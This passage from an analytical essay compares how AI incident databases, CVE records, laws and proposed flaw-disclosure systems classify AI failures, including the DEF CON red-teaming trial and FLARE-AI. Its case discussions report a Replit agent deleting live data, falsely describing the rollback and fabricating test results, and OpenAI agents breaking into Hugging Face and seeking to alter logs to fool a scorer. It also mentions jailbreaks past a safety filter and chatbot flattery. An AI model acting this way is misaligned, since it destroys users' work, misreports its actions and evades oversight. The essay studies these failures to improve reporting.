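Editors file harm that has not happened yet separately, as "issues". An unexploited vulnerability is normally an issue, and so is a false answer that nobody relied on. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call the definition of an incident "eventy", because a risk must be realised before it counts as one. If a model invented a package name, that would therefore be an issue until it harmed somebody, whereas the CVE rules could cover a tool that installs such packages even if nobody has exploited it yet.

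The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) treats near misses differently. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A near miss is a "hazard", meaning an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Financial losses count as harm to property, so Moffatt's would qualify. The definitions cover malfunctions as well as intentional and unintentional misuse, so they don't require an attacker.

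A third repository, AIAAIC, collects "incidents and controversies" involving AI, algorithms and automation. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC expresses particular interest in demonstrable harm and in controversies made worse by a lack of transparency, and does not mention attackers.

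The three repositories could therefore classify the same event differently. Suppose a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a criminal who has cloned a relative's voice. The AI Incident Database would record this as an incident, and AIAAIC probably would too if the story became public. The OECD would record it as a hazard.

### The deleted database as an incident

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* covers the Replit agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's data. Its one short paragraph of description lists the deletion, the false claim about the rollback, and test results and data that the agent made up. The word "reportedly" appears three times because the editors record public allegations without investigating them.

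Other fields give the date and list those harmed: SaaStr, Lemkin, users of the SaaStr database, and developers who use Replit for live products. Replit, "Replit AI agent" and several general kinds of software are each listed as both developer and deployer, although Atherton and McGregor tell editors in their current guide to keep products out of those fields. The entry does not name the language model behind the agent or give any software versions.

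The entry cites five news articles as evidence. A label shows that somebody responded to the incident, and one of the articles reports an apology by Replit's chief executive. An editor has linked the entry to a similar case from the same month, in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, reportedly deleted a user's files after misreading a sequence of commands. The automatic suggestions of similar incidents are less helpful, and include one about a security robot that fell into a fountain.

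A CVE record for the same failure would need different information:

| | Incident 1152 | A CVE record |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The deletion on 18 July 2025 | The conditions that let an agent delete live data |
| Product | Replit's agent and platform, without versions | Replit's platform, with the affected versions or dates |
| People harmed | Named people, companies and groups | Not needed |
| Cause | "Lack of capability or robustness" | A weakness such as excessive permissions |
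| Severity | Not given | Usually a CVSS score |
| Remedy | A label showing that somebody responded | The corrected version, if there is one |

Users can do much more with the record for OpenAI's Codex, which identifies the faulty versions, the cause and the version that fixed the bug. The fields of Incident 1152 don't contain enough information to write such a record, since they include nothing about Replit's default settings or the agent's permissions. But the Codex record doesn't show whether anyone lost files.

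The OECD's entry for the Replit case, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), contains a mistake. Its AI-generated explanation states that the deletion led to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. The OECD's method makes such mistakes hard to avoid. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models choose the events from news coverage and write the summaries when an event enters the monitor. The system adds further articles for only four days, and later ones may end up as a separate event, so a correction or a fix that arrives a week later could easily be missing from the original entry.

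### Classifying by cause and by harm

The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Some schemes cover why an incident happened. For example, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure caused the harm, such as biased data in a face recognition system. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", and Krawczyk and colleagues note that they can also attach the passage that supports it. Separating known from potential labels is useful for incidents like Replit's, where news articles make the agent's task clear but readers can only guess at the technical cause.

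Under the MIT taxonomy of causes, a language model classified Incident 1152 as "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment".

Other schemes classify the harm. CSET's framework requires that someone or something has been harmed, or is at risk of harm, and that the harm is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. It separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and its categories include physical injury, financial loss, differential treatment and violations of privacy. Moffatt's case would be a financial loss that occurred, whatever kind of chatbot Air Canada was using.

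MIT also sorts incidents into seven domains. These mix harms, such as "misinformation" and "discrimination and toxicity", with causes, such as "malicious actors and misuse", although Sidhu and colleagues class them as a taxonomy of harm. Replit's deletion went into the domain for AI system failures, under "lack of capability or robustness". Another subdomain there covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals, which might also suit an agent that ignored repeated instructions. OWASP took a similar view when it used Replit as its example of a rogue agent. Choosing between the two subdomains depends on what happened inside the agent, which is hard to judge from five news articles.

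### How many incidents were unintentional

In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gave totals for 988 classified incidents. Of these, 560 (57%) were unintentional, 416 (42%) were intentional, and 12 were neither or unclear. Only 76 came under "privacy and security", the domain that includes attacks on AI systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs a tracker based on the same database, puts the intentional share at about half. Its total is now 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

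The share of accidents used to look larger. In an early set of 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, coders using a CSET scheme classified 72 as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as deliberate or expected. The tracker codes incidents differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they fit its trend. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud and scams. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The number of accidents could still have risen, because the database grew quickly from just over 750 incidents in 2024.

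These percentages are rough. A language model run by Arcola AI assigns the labels from the text of the reports. According to one of the tracker's pages, which cites a forthcoming article, the model's labels match expert consensus about as closely as two experts' labels match each other. According to another page, nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. Both pages say the patterns are best treated as indicative.

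MIT's "unintentional" also differs slightly from "non-adversarial". MIT calls an outcome intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, whether a person or an AI system was pursuing it. The Hugging Face break-in could therefore count as intentional, because the agents meant to get in, even though no person wanted them to.

An incident is also a poor unit for measuring harm, since one entry may describe a single bad court filing and another a fault that affected thousands of people. The figures are good enough to show that accidents make up a large part of the public record, perhaps half, and that a catalogue restricted to attacks would miss them, but not to estimate how much of the damage accidents cause.

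### Reporting duties in law

The laws that Sidhu and colleagues compare use much narrower definitions, and none of them defines "incident" in general. The EU's AI Act covers a "serious incident", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
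- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 gives a company 2 days to notify the authorities of a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for any other reportable harm. These deadlines are the same whether or not an attacker was involved. Near misses don't have to be reported.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, requires only a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours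 to tell an appropriate authority.

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version applied only to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

Only one of California's four kinds of incident, the theft or alteration of a model's weights, suggests an intruder, and it has to be reported only if somebody is hurt. Few of the accidents that people encounter would qualify. Moffatt's loss was far too small to meet either the European or the Californian definition. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. Nobody was injured, so it would not count in California as a loss of control. It might count as deception of the developer, since the agents looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, but they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. A regulator would also have to decide whether the episode had raised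 the risk of catastrophe.

### Incident records as a tool for repair

An incident database would be of limited help to an engineer trying to prevent another Replit deletion. Public databases depend heavily on the press, and Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told TIME that all the reporting in the world is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, famous companies and spectacular events to be over-represented. If a small business's agent deletes its customer list, the incident will probably never be recorded.

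The missing version numbers matter more for AI than for most products. Atherton and McGregor warn that a system can change substantially under the same brand name, so an incident from 2022 may involve a different system from the one on sale in 2026. Someone choosing a coding agent therefore cannot tell from Incident 1152 whether Replit's current product has the same problem.

An entry in an AI incident database doesn't oblige anyone to fix the fault. Most entries begin with a public story, so the developer has no chance to prepare a fix before publication. That could be dangerous if criminals can exploit the fault.

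Inconsistent use makes the taxonomies less useful. Sidhu and colleagues found that none covers the whole database, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries contain only the basic fields, so someone searching for every accident caused by excessive permissions would have to read many descriptions.

Similar accidents have kept happening. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* describes how a Cursor agent, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and backups in April 2026. This also disrupted the car rental businesses that use PocketOS's software. Later entries in the AI Incident Database describe a deletion by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a database reset by Claude Opus 5.

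This repetition hardly proves that incident databases fail, because nobody knows how many developers read the first entry and changed their settings. A single deletion could be bad luck, but four cases involving different products suggest that developers are giving agents too much power over live data. The PocketOS entry also describes a specific weakness, since the agent reportedly used an access token with very broad permissions at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway helped recover the data and improved its safeguards. A CNA could use the incident record to start investigating whether that token deserved a CVE ID.

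The best reply to these criticisms is that incident records have other purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several, including finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and helping insurers estimate losses. Incident records also help hold companies responsible. The AI Incident Database can record a court order, a refund or an apology as a response to an incident, which a CVE record has no natural place for. An entry on the airline's chatbot could therefore show that a tribunal ordered compensation.

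Some of the gaps would also be easy to close. The European Commission's draft reporting template has fields for a product's serial or batch number and its software version. Sidhu and colleagues propose a short first report, with technical details to follow. They also propose that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, which would be much better than guessing the cause from a news story.

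### What counts as one incident

Sidhu and colleagues list the definition of an incident among the field's open problems. They say differences between official definitions cause difficulty because legal duties depend on those definitions, but that several taxonomies can usefully coexist. People disagree most about how much companies should have to report. Some researchers want mandatory reports of every incident and near miss, because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. Others worry about the work this would create for companies and for the authorities that read the reports. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

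The Commission's template has a field for an incident's end date, which could mean either the day the harm stopped or the day the company fixed the system. For a chatbot's false answer, those dates could be years apart, and the company might never fix the system.

Counting incidents is even harder when one model harms many people slightly. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1,000 people a month, editors could record one incident, a thousand, or one for each company that uses the model. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, they might record none, because a study that reports only a failure rate, without identifiable events, counts as an issue rather than an incident. A statistical disparity between groups also counts as an issue, so a chatbot's bias against speakers of a minority language could stay out of the incident records too.

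## Reporting systems that accept any flaw and sort it afterwards

A chatbot's bias against speakers of a minority language could therefore be missing from both the CVE list and the incident databases. To prevent such gaps, some researchers propose a single form through which anyone could report any failure. The recipients would then decide whether it called for a CVE ID, an incident record or something else. The CVE list could stay narrow, and people who report accidents would get help from the same coordinators as people who report attacks.

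### From security policies to any policy

These researchers call anything such a form accepts a "flaw". Under Longpre and colleagues' definition, a flaw can breach any policy, written or unwritten, while the second part of the CVE definition covers only security policies.

With this small change in wording, many more failures count as flaws, because nobody has to show that an attacker could gain anything. The airline's false answer counts because customers can expect an airline to describe its own refunds correctly. The flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o and the worse service for speakers of a minority language also count.

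But somebody then has to decide what the policy is. Almost everyone agrees that strangers should not run programs on an rsync server, but there is much less agreement about how agreeable a chatbot should be or which political questions it should decline to answer. An "implicit policy" could turn out to be whatever the reporter expected. Longpre and colleagues concede that defining a reportable flaw involves normative choices about acceptable AI behaviour, and that others may dispute their categories.

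*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, had earlier left this decision largely to the developer. It defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". Anyone can then check a reported failure against a document. But if a developer promises very little, few failures count as flaws. One of the paper's sample statements describes a language model with no protections, for which prompt injection would not be reportable.

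Cattell and his co-authors also make flaws and vulnerabilities look further apart than they are. The CVE definition they quote covers exploitation and harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, but omits the part about security policy. Some failures they would move to a new system, such as an agent's accidental deletion of data, might already qualify for a CVE ID.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

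Under their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the developer publishes a model card before anyone finds a problem. A model card normally describes a model, but this one covers the whole system, including any filters around the model. It states the system's intent, preferably as measurable promises, and its scope, which lists known problems that the developer does not expect to fix within a year. One sample promise is that, for customers with more than 100 machines, a malware detector should wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless files and miss 10% of malicious ones.

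A person who finds a problem then submits the inputs, the outputs and an argument that they violate the card. A single example is enough to file a report, but often not enough to establish a flaw, because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. The detector's developer had promised about 10 false alarms per 10,000 harmless files. Finding 12 in that many files would not show a flaw, but finding 50 would be strong evidence that the developer had broken that promise. The reporter must also have chosen the files fairly, since 50 false alarms on unusually suspicious-looking files would reveal little about ordinary use. Some failures are so serious that a developer should act on one example.

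The developer first checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the intent. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators, who may examine confidential data that the developer would not show to the reporter. Cattell and colleagues call this panel the main component of their process. Companies have refused reports of hallucination because the model was behaving as expected. Under this process, those reporters could have appealed, and the panel would have had to agree with the refusal for it to stand.

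An accepted flaw would go on a new list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE. The system would keep the reporter's examples and rerun them on later versions of the model, because a failure that disappears after one round of training can return after another.

The proposal also limits the protection developers can get from promising little. If enough people use a general-purpose model for a task, the card would have to cover that task even if the developer never intended it. Cattell and his co-authors suggest setting the threshold as a percentage of users or a number of deployments, but do not give a figure. A low threshold would make developers responsible for uses they had warned against, while a high one would leave out small groups of users.

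### The trial at DEF CON

Nobody had tried this process when its designers published it. AI Village set out to test parts of it at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that screens out harmful requests and answers. The organisers deliberately wrote a model card with claims that OLMo could not meet. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports over two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available in prizes.

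Each report was in effect a short scientific paper that needed review. The panel sent most of them back at the first stage because the flaw was not significant. Participants were used to security work, where one working exploit is enough to prove a flaw, and many submitted a single prompt that got past the filter, but the panel wanted evidence that the filter failed systematically. Participants also concentrated on getting harmful outputs, although the card's claims were broad enough that they could have looked for many harmless failures. An open form alone may therefore not produce many reports of accidents if most of its users trained as attackers.

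The panel changed its rules during the event. It introduced $50 prizes for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures, and soon received many jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce. It stopped paying for those at the end of the first day. One security engineer, frustrated by both the original standard and the change, kept talking to the panel, learned to demonstrate systematic failures and left with $2,350. This outcome is encouraging, but it took a lot of staff time for one reporter.

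The organisers had planned everything in three months and joined four software tools, none of which let participants label outputs as safe or unsafe. While processing reports, they discovered that they had connected WildGuard more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system gave OLMo an extra instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore, instead of sending the user a guaranteed refusal. Many reports therefore reflected how the organisers had assembled the system rather than a fault in either model. Participants could not have known this, and customers of commercial chatbots usually couldn't either.

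The result most relevant to accidents came from a policy researcher who asked OLMo for legal advice. The model readily gave some, including false and invented information. The card seemed to permit this use, so the panel accepted the report and changed the card to exclude legal advice. In two earlier cases, lawyers had filed court papers citing decisions that chatbots had invented. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to the card to make a repeat much less likely among responsible users.

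That seems optimistic, because the model had not changed and a lawyer in a hurry may never read the model card. The revised card was still useful to companies deciding whether to build a legal product on OLMo. But under a definition that depends on declared intent, a developer can close a flaw by withdrawing the promise, and the next user who asks for legal advice may get the same false answer.

The trial did not test the independent panel, the part of the proposal that differs most from the CVE process. Longpre and colleagues later wrote that independent adjudicators had mediated disputes, but McGregor and colleagues, several of whom took part in the trial, describe a "vendor panel" from OLMo's own safety programme, assisted by volunteers who took the participants' perspective. Nobody yet knows how companies would respond if outsiders overruled them.

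### One report for many recipients

Even a willing developer can fix only its own model, and the same flaw often affects several. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 paper by 34 authors that proposes a standard flaw report, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and bounties that cover safety as well as security. Reports of flaws in a model's outputs should include how often the bad output appears. The paper also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who could help, such as the model's developer, companies that build products on it and the sites that host it, and would publish the report after a delay.

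*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how recipients could subscribe to the reports they need. Meta might receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency might ask for every report tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI in 2026 as an attempt to build part of such a system. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and several AI incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. To identify the model, most asked only for its name, although developers said they also needed the version, the user's location, and whether the user had reached the model through a website, another company's product or a direct connection. Without those details, a developer may be unable to reproduce the failure.

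Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more information. FLARE-AI therefore has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and shows reporters only those that apply to their case. Some academics pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation may do little harm to each person but a lot to society, so reporters now rate individual and societal harm separately. Separate ratings suit accidents much better than a CVSS score does.

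Reporters begin with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve sexual abuse material depicting children, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the normal process stops and the reporter is directed to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which further questions appear and whether the report is classified as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

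At the end, the software produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw. The reporter can send the report to developers, security agencies and incident databases of their choice, or only download it. The report can also go to VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. According to CMU, CERT/CC staff can alert other companies whose products may share the problem and issue a CVE ID if one is warranted. A person who reports an accident therefore doesn't need to know whether it meets the CVE definition.

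### The question about bad intent

The second question is about what somebody could do with a flaw, not what caused it, so the answer would be yes for many accidental failures. A criminal can register a package name that a model invented. An attacker could plant instructions that make a coding agent delete a database, as Replit's did without an attacker. Even the airline's chatbot might qualify, since a dishonest customer could get it to promise a generous refund and then demand the money. A criminal would also have obvious uses for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. All four cases could end up in the same branch of the form, although no person set out to cause any of them.

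This matters because answering yes brings up further questions about attackers. Longpre and colleagues' sample report describes someone extracting part of a model's weights through ordinary queries. It has fields for the attacker's resources and objectives and is labelled "Malicious Use", although it lists "testing" as how the flaw was found. A security researcher might not mind that label. A customer reporting that a chatbot gave a false refund rule would have no sensible answers about an attacker, and might describe an imaginary attack instead of saying how often the chatbot was wrong.

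The question about possible misuse is still worth asking, because recipients need to know whether publishing a flaw early would help criminals. But the answer should not be used to classify the failure. A second question, such as "Did anyone deliberately cause this?", would separate accidents from attacks, and reporters could answer "unknown". Researchers could then count non-adversarial failures, which they cannot do reliably from the answer about misuse.

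### What works so far

FLARE-AI is at an early stage. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a working demonstration on 1 July. People could fill in the form and download a finished report, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, the software produced a list of intended recipients. Several developers and coordinators had helped design the system and promised to connect to it.

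Nobody has yet measured whether this kind of reporting system leads to more reports, faster triage or more repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research. In their user tests, security researchers reported real flaws they had found earlier and pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the designers then fixed. These tests are decent evidence that experts can complete the form, but not that ordinary customers will find it or that companies will act on the reports. Most of the organisations consulted were in North America and Europe.

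Making reports easier to send could also bring in more bad ones. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) describes how poor and fabricated reports overwhelmed companies and projects including Bugcrowd and curl, and led some organisations to suspend their programmes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a researcher might now need a day or more to report one flaw to a dozen organisations. That effort burdens honest researchers, but it also discourages careless ones. If a single form sent each report to all twelve organisations, one fabricated report could waste time at every one of them.

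After DEF CON, McGregor and colleagues recommended filtering reports by each person's record of useful submissions, as Bugcrowd does for its clients. This is hard to combine with anonymous reporting, which FLARE-AI permits because some reporters fear retaliation. Coordinators could perhaps read anonymous reports first and forward only the credible ones, but they would need more staff.

FLARE-AI also doesn't solve one of the problems CVE was created to solve, which is giving each flaw a single shared name. Its sample report has a long, random-looking identifier that distinguishes it from other reports, but if ten people reported the same flaw, somebody would still have to match the reports and name the flaw. Security researchers told the designers that slightly different prompts could produce many near-duplicate reports, and suggested software that compares reports by meaning. The Common Flaws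 and Exposures list would have provided shared names, but its editors would have had to decide when two models that behave similarly have the same flaw.

### Four ways to arrange the records

A vulnerability catalogue can exclude failures without a security impact, as OpenAI largely does when it assigns CVE IDs. It can include them all, as CORTEX does. It can include them and add a column for the kind of failure, which is roughly AVID's approach. Or it can list only failures with a security impact, but share a reporting form and coordinators with separate records for other flaws and incidents.

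| Design | What counts as a vulnerability | Where other failures go | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | Failures with a security impact | Customer service, the press or nowhere | A list that helps people decide what to patch | Reports of accidents may reach nobody who can act |
| Absorb | Every flaw | The same list | Reporters can use an existing process | Severity scores and repair deadlines often make no sense |
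| Separate column | Every flaw, labelled by kind | The same catalogue, under another label | Readers can search by kind of failure | A label does not ensure that anyone hears of the problem |
| Shared intake, separate records | Failures with a security impact | Flaw records and incident databases | One report can reach everyone concerned | Somebody must pay for sorting, and few have tried it |

If the catalogue excludes the airline's false answer, Moffatt can still complain to the airline, and any public record depends on journalists or a tribunal. If the catalogue lists it as a vulnerability, the airline's security team might receive an entry with a severity score of 0 and no patch to install. A separate column would give the entry a better label, such as "performance", but would not require anyone to notify the airline. Shared intake would produce an incident record and could notify both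 the airline and the chatbot's supplier. However, FLARE-AI uses the AI system's name to suggest recipients, and a customer on an airline's website often cannot see that name. Under every design, the airline would still decide whether to correct the chatbot or make it quote the refund page.

The deleted database involves two companies' products, because Replit controlled the agent's access while a language model produced its behaviour. A narrow list could give Replit's default settings a CVE ID and omit the agent's disregard for instructions. An absorbing list would probably add a second entry for the agent's behaviour, with no obvious way to close it. With a separate column, security teams could find the access problem under one label and model developers the behaviour under another. Shared intake could send the whole account to both Replit and the model's developer, and lead to linked CVE,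 flaw and incident records. Replit could then restrict the agent's access within days, and the developer could use the case to test future models. Shared intake has a clearer advantage here than in the other three cases, because the developer cannot train the model against a deletion it never hears about.

Invented package names affect even more organisations. Under exclusion, each coding tool that installs unchecked packages could get a CVE ID and its maker would add a check, but the models' developers might not be told. Absorbing the models' tendency to invent names as well could give every model on the market a permanent entry. A separate column could record both the error rate and the possible attack, but developers would have to look for the entry. Through shared intake, a researcher could notify all five developers whose models invented the same 104 names, and CERT/CC could ask the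 package registries to block those names. The recipients would probably keep the names private until they were blocked, although early publication might do little harm, since Churilov found that strangers registered public and private names at the same rate.

When Hugging Face was broken into, it could not have named the system responsible. According to Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents had done it. A form that uses the model's name to decide who receives a report would have been of limited use during those days, though CERT/CC could have warned other companies about the intrusion. The CVE entries for JFrog's product and JFrog's repairs would be the same under all four designs.

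The designs would treat the agents' readiness to attack differently. A narrow list would omit it. An absorbing list would call it a vulnerability in a model that the public could not use, and security teams elsewhere would have nothing to patch. A separate column could label it as a safety failure, which would at least let other developers find it. Shared intake could give it its own flaw record, which OpenAI would use to change its training and outside evaluators would use to test later models. OpenAI has begun to keep something like this for itself. *OpenAI Says This Is When and How It Will Announce New Model Misbehavior* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company published a framework in September for disclosing such behaviour, and admitted in the same post that for most of its history its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Hugging Face and other outsiders would still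 need a way to add what they had seen, particularly when OpenAI had not noticed it.
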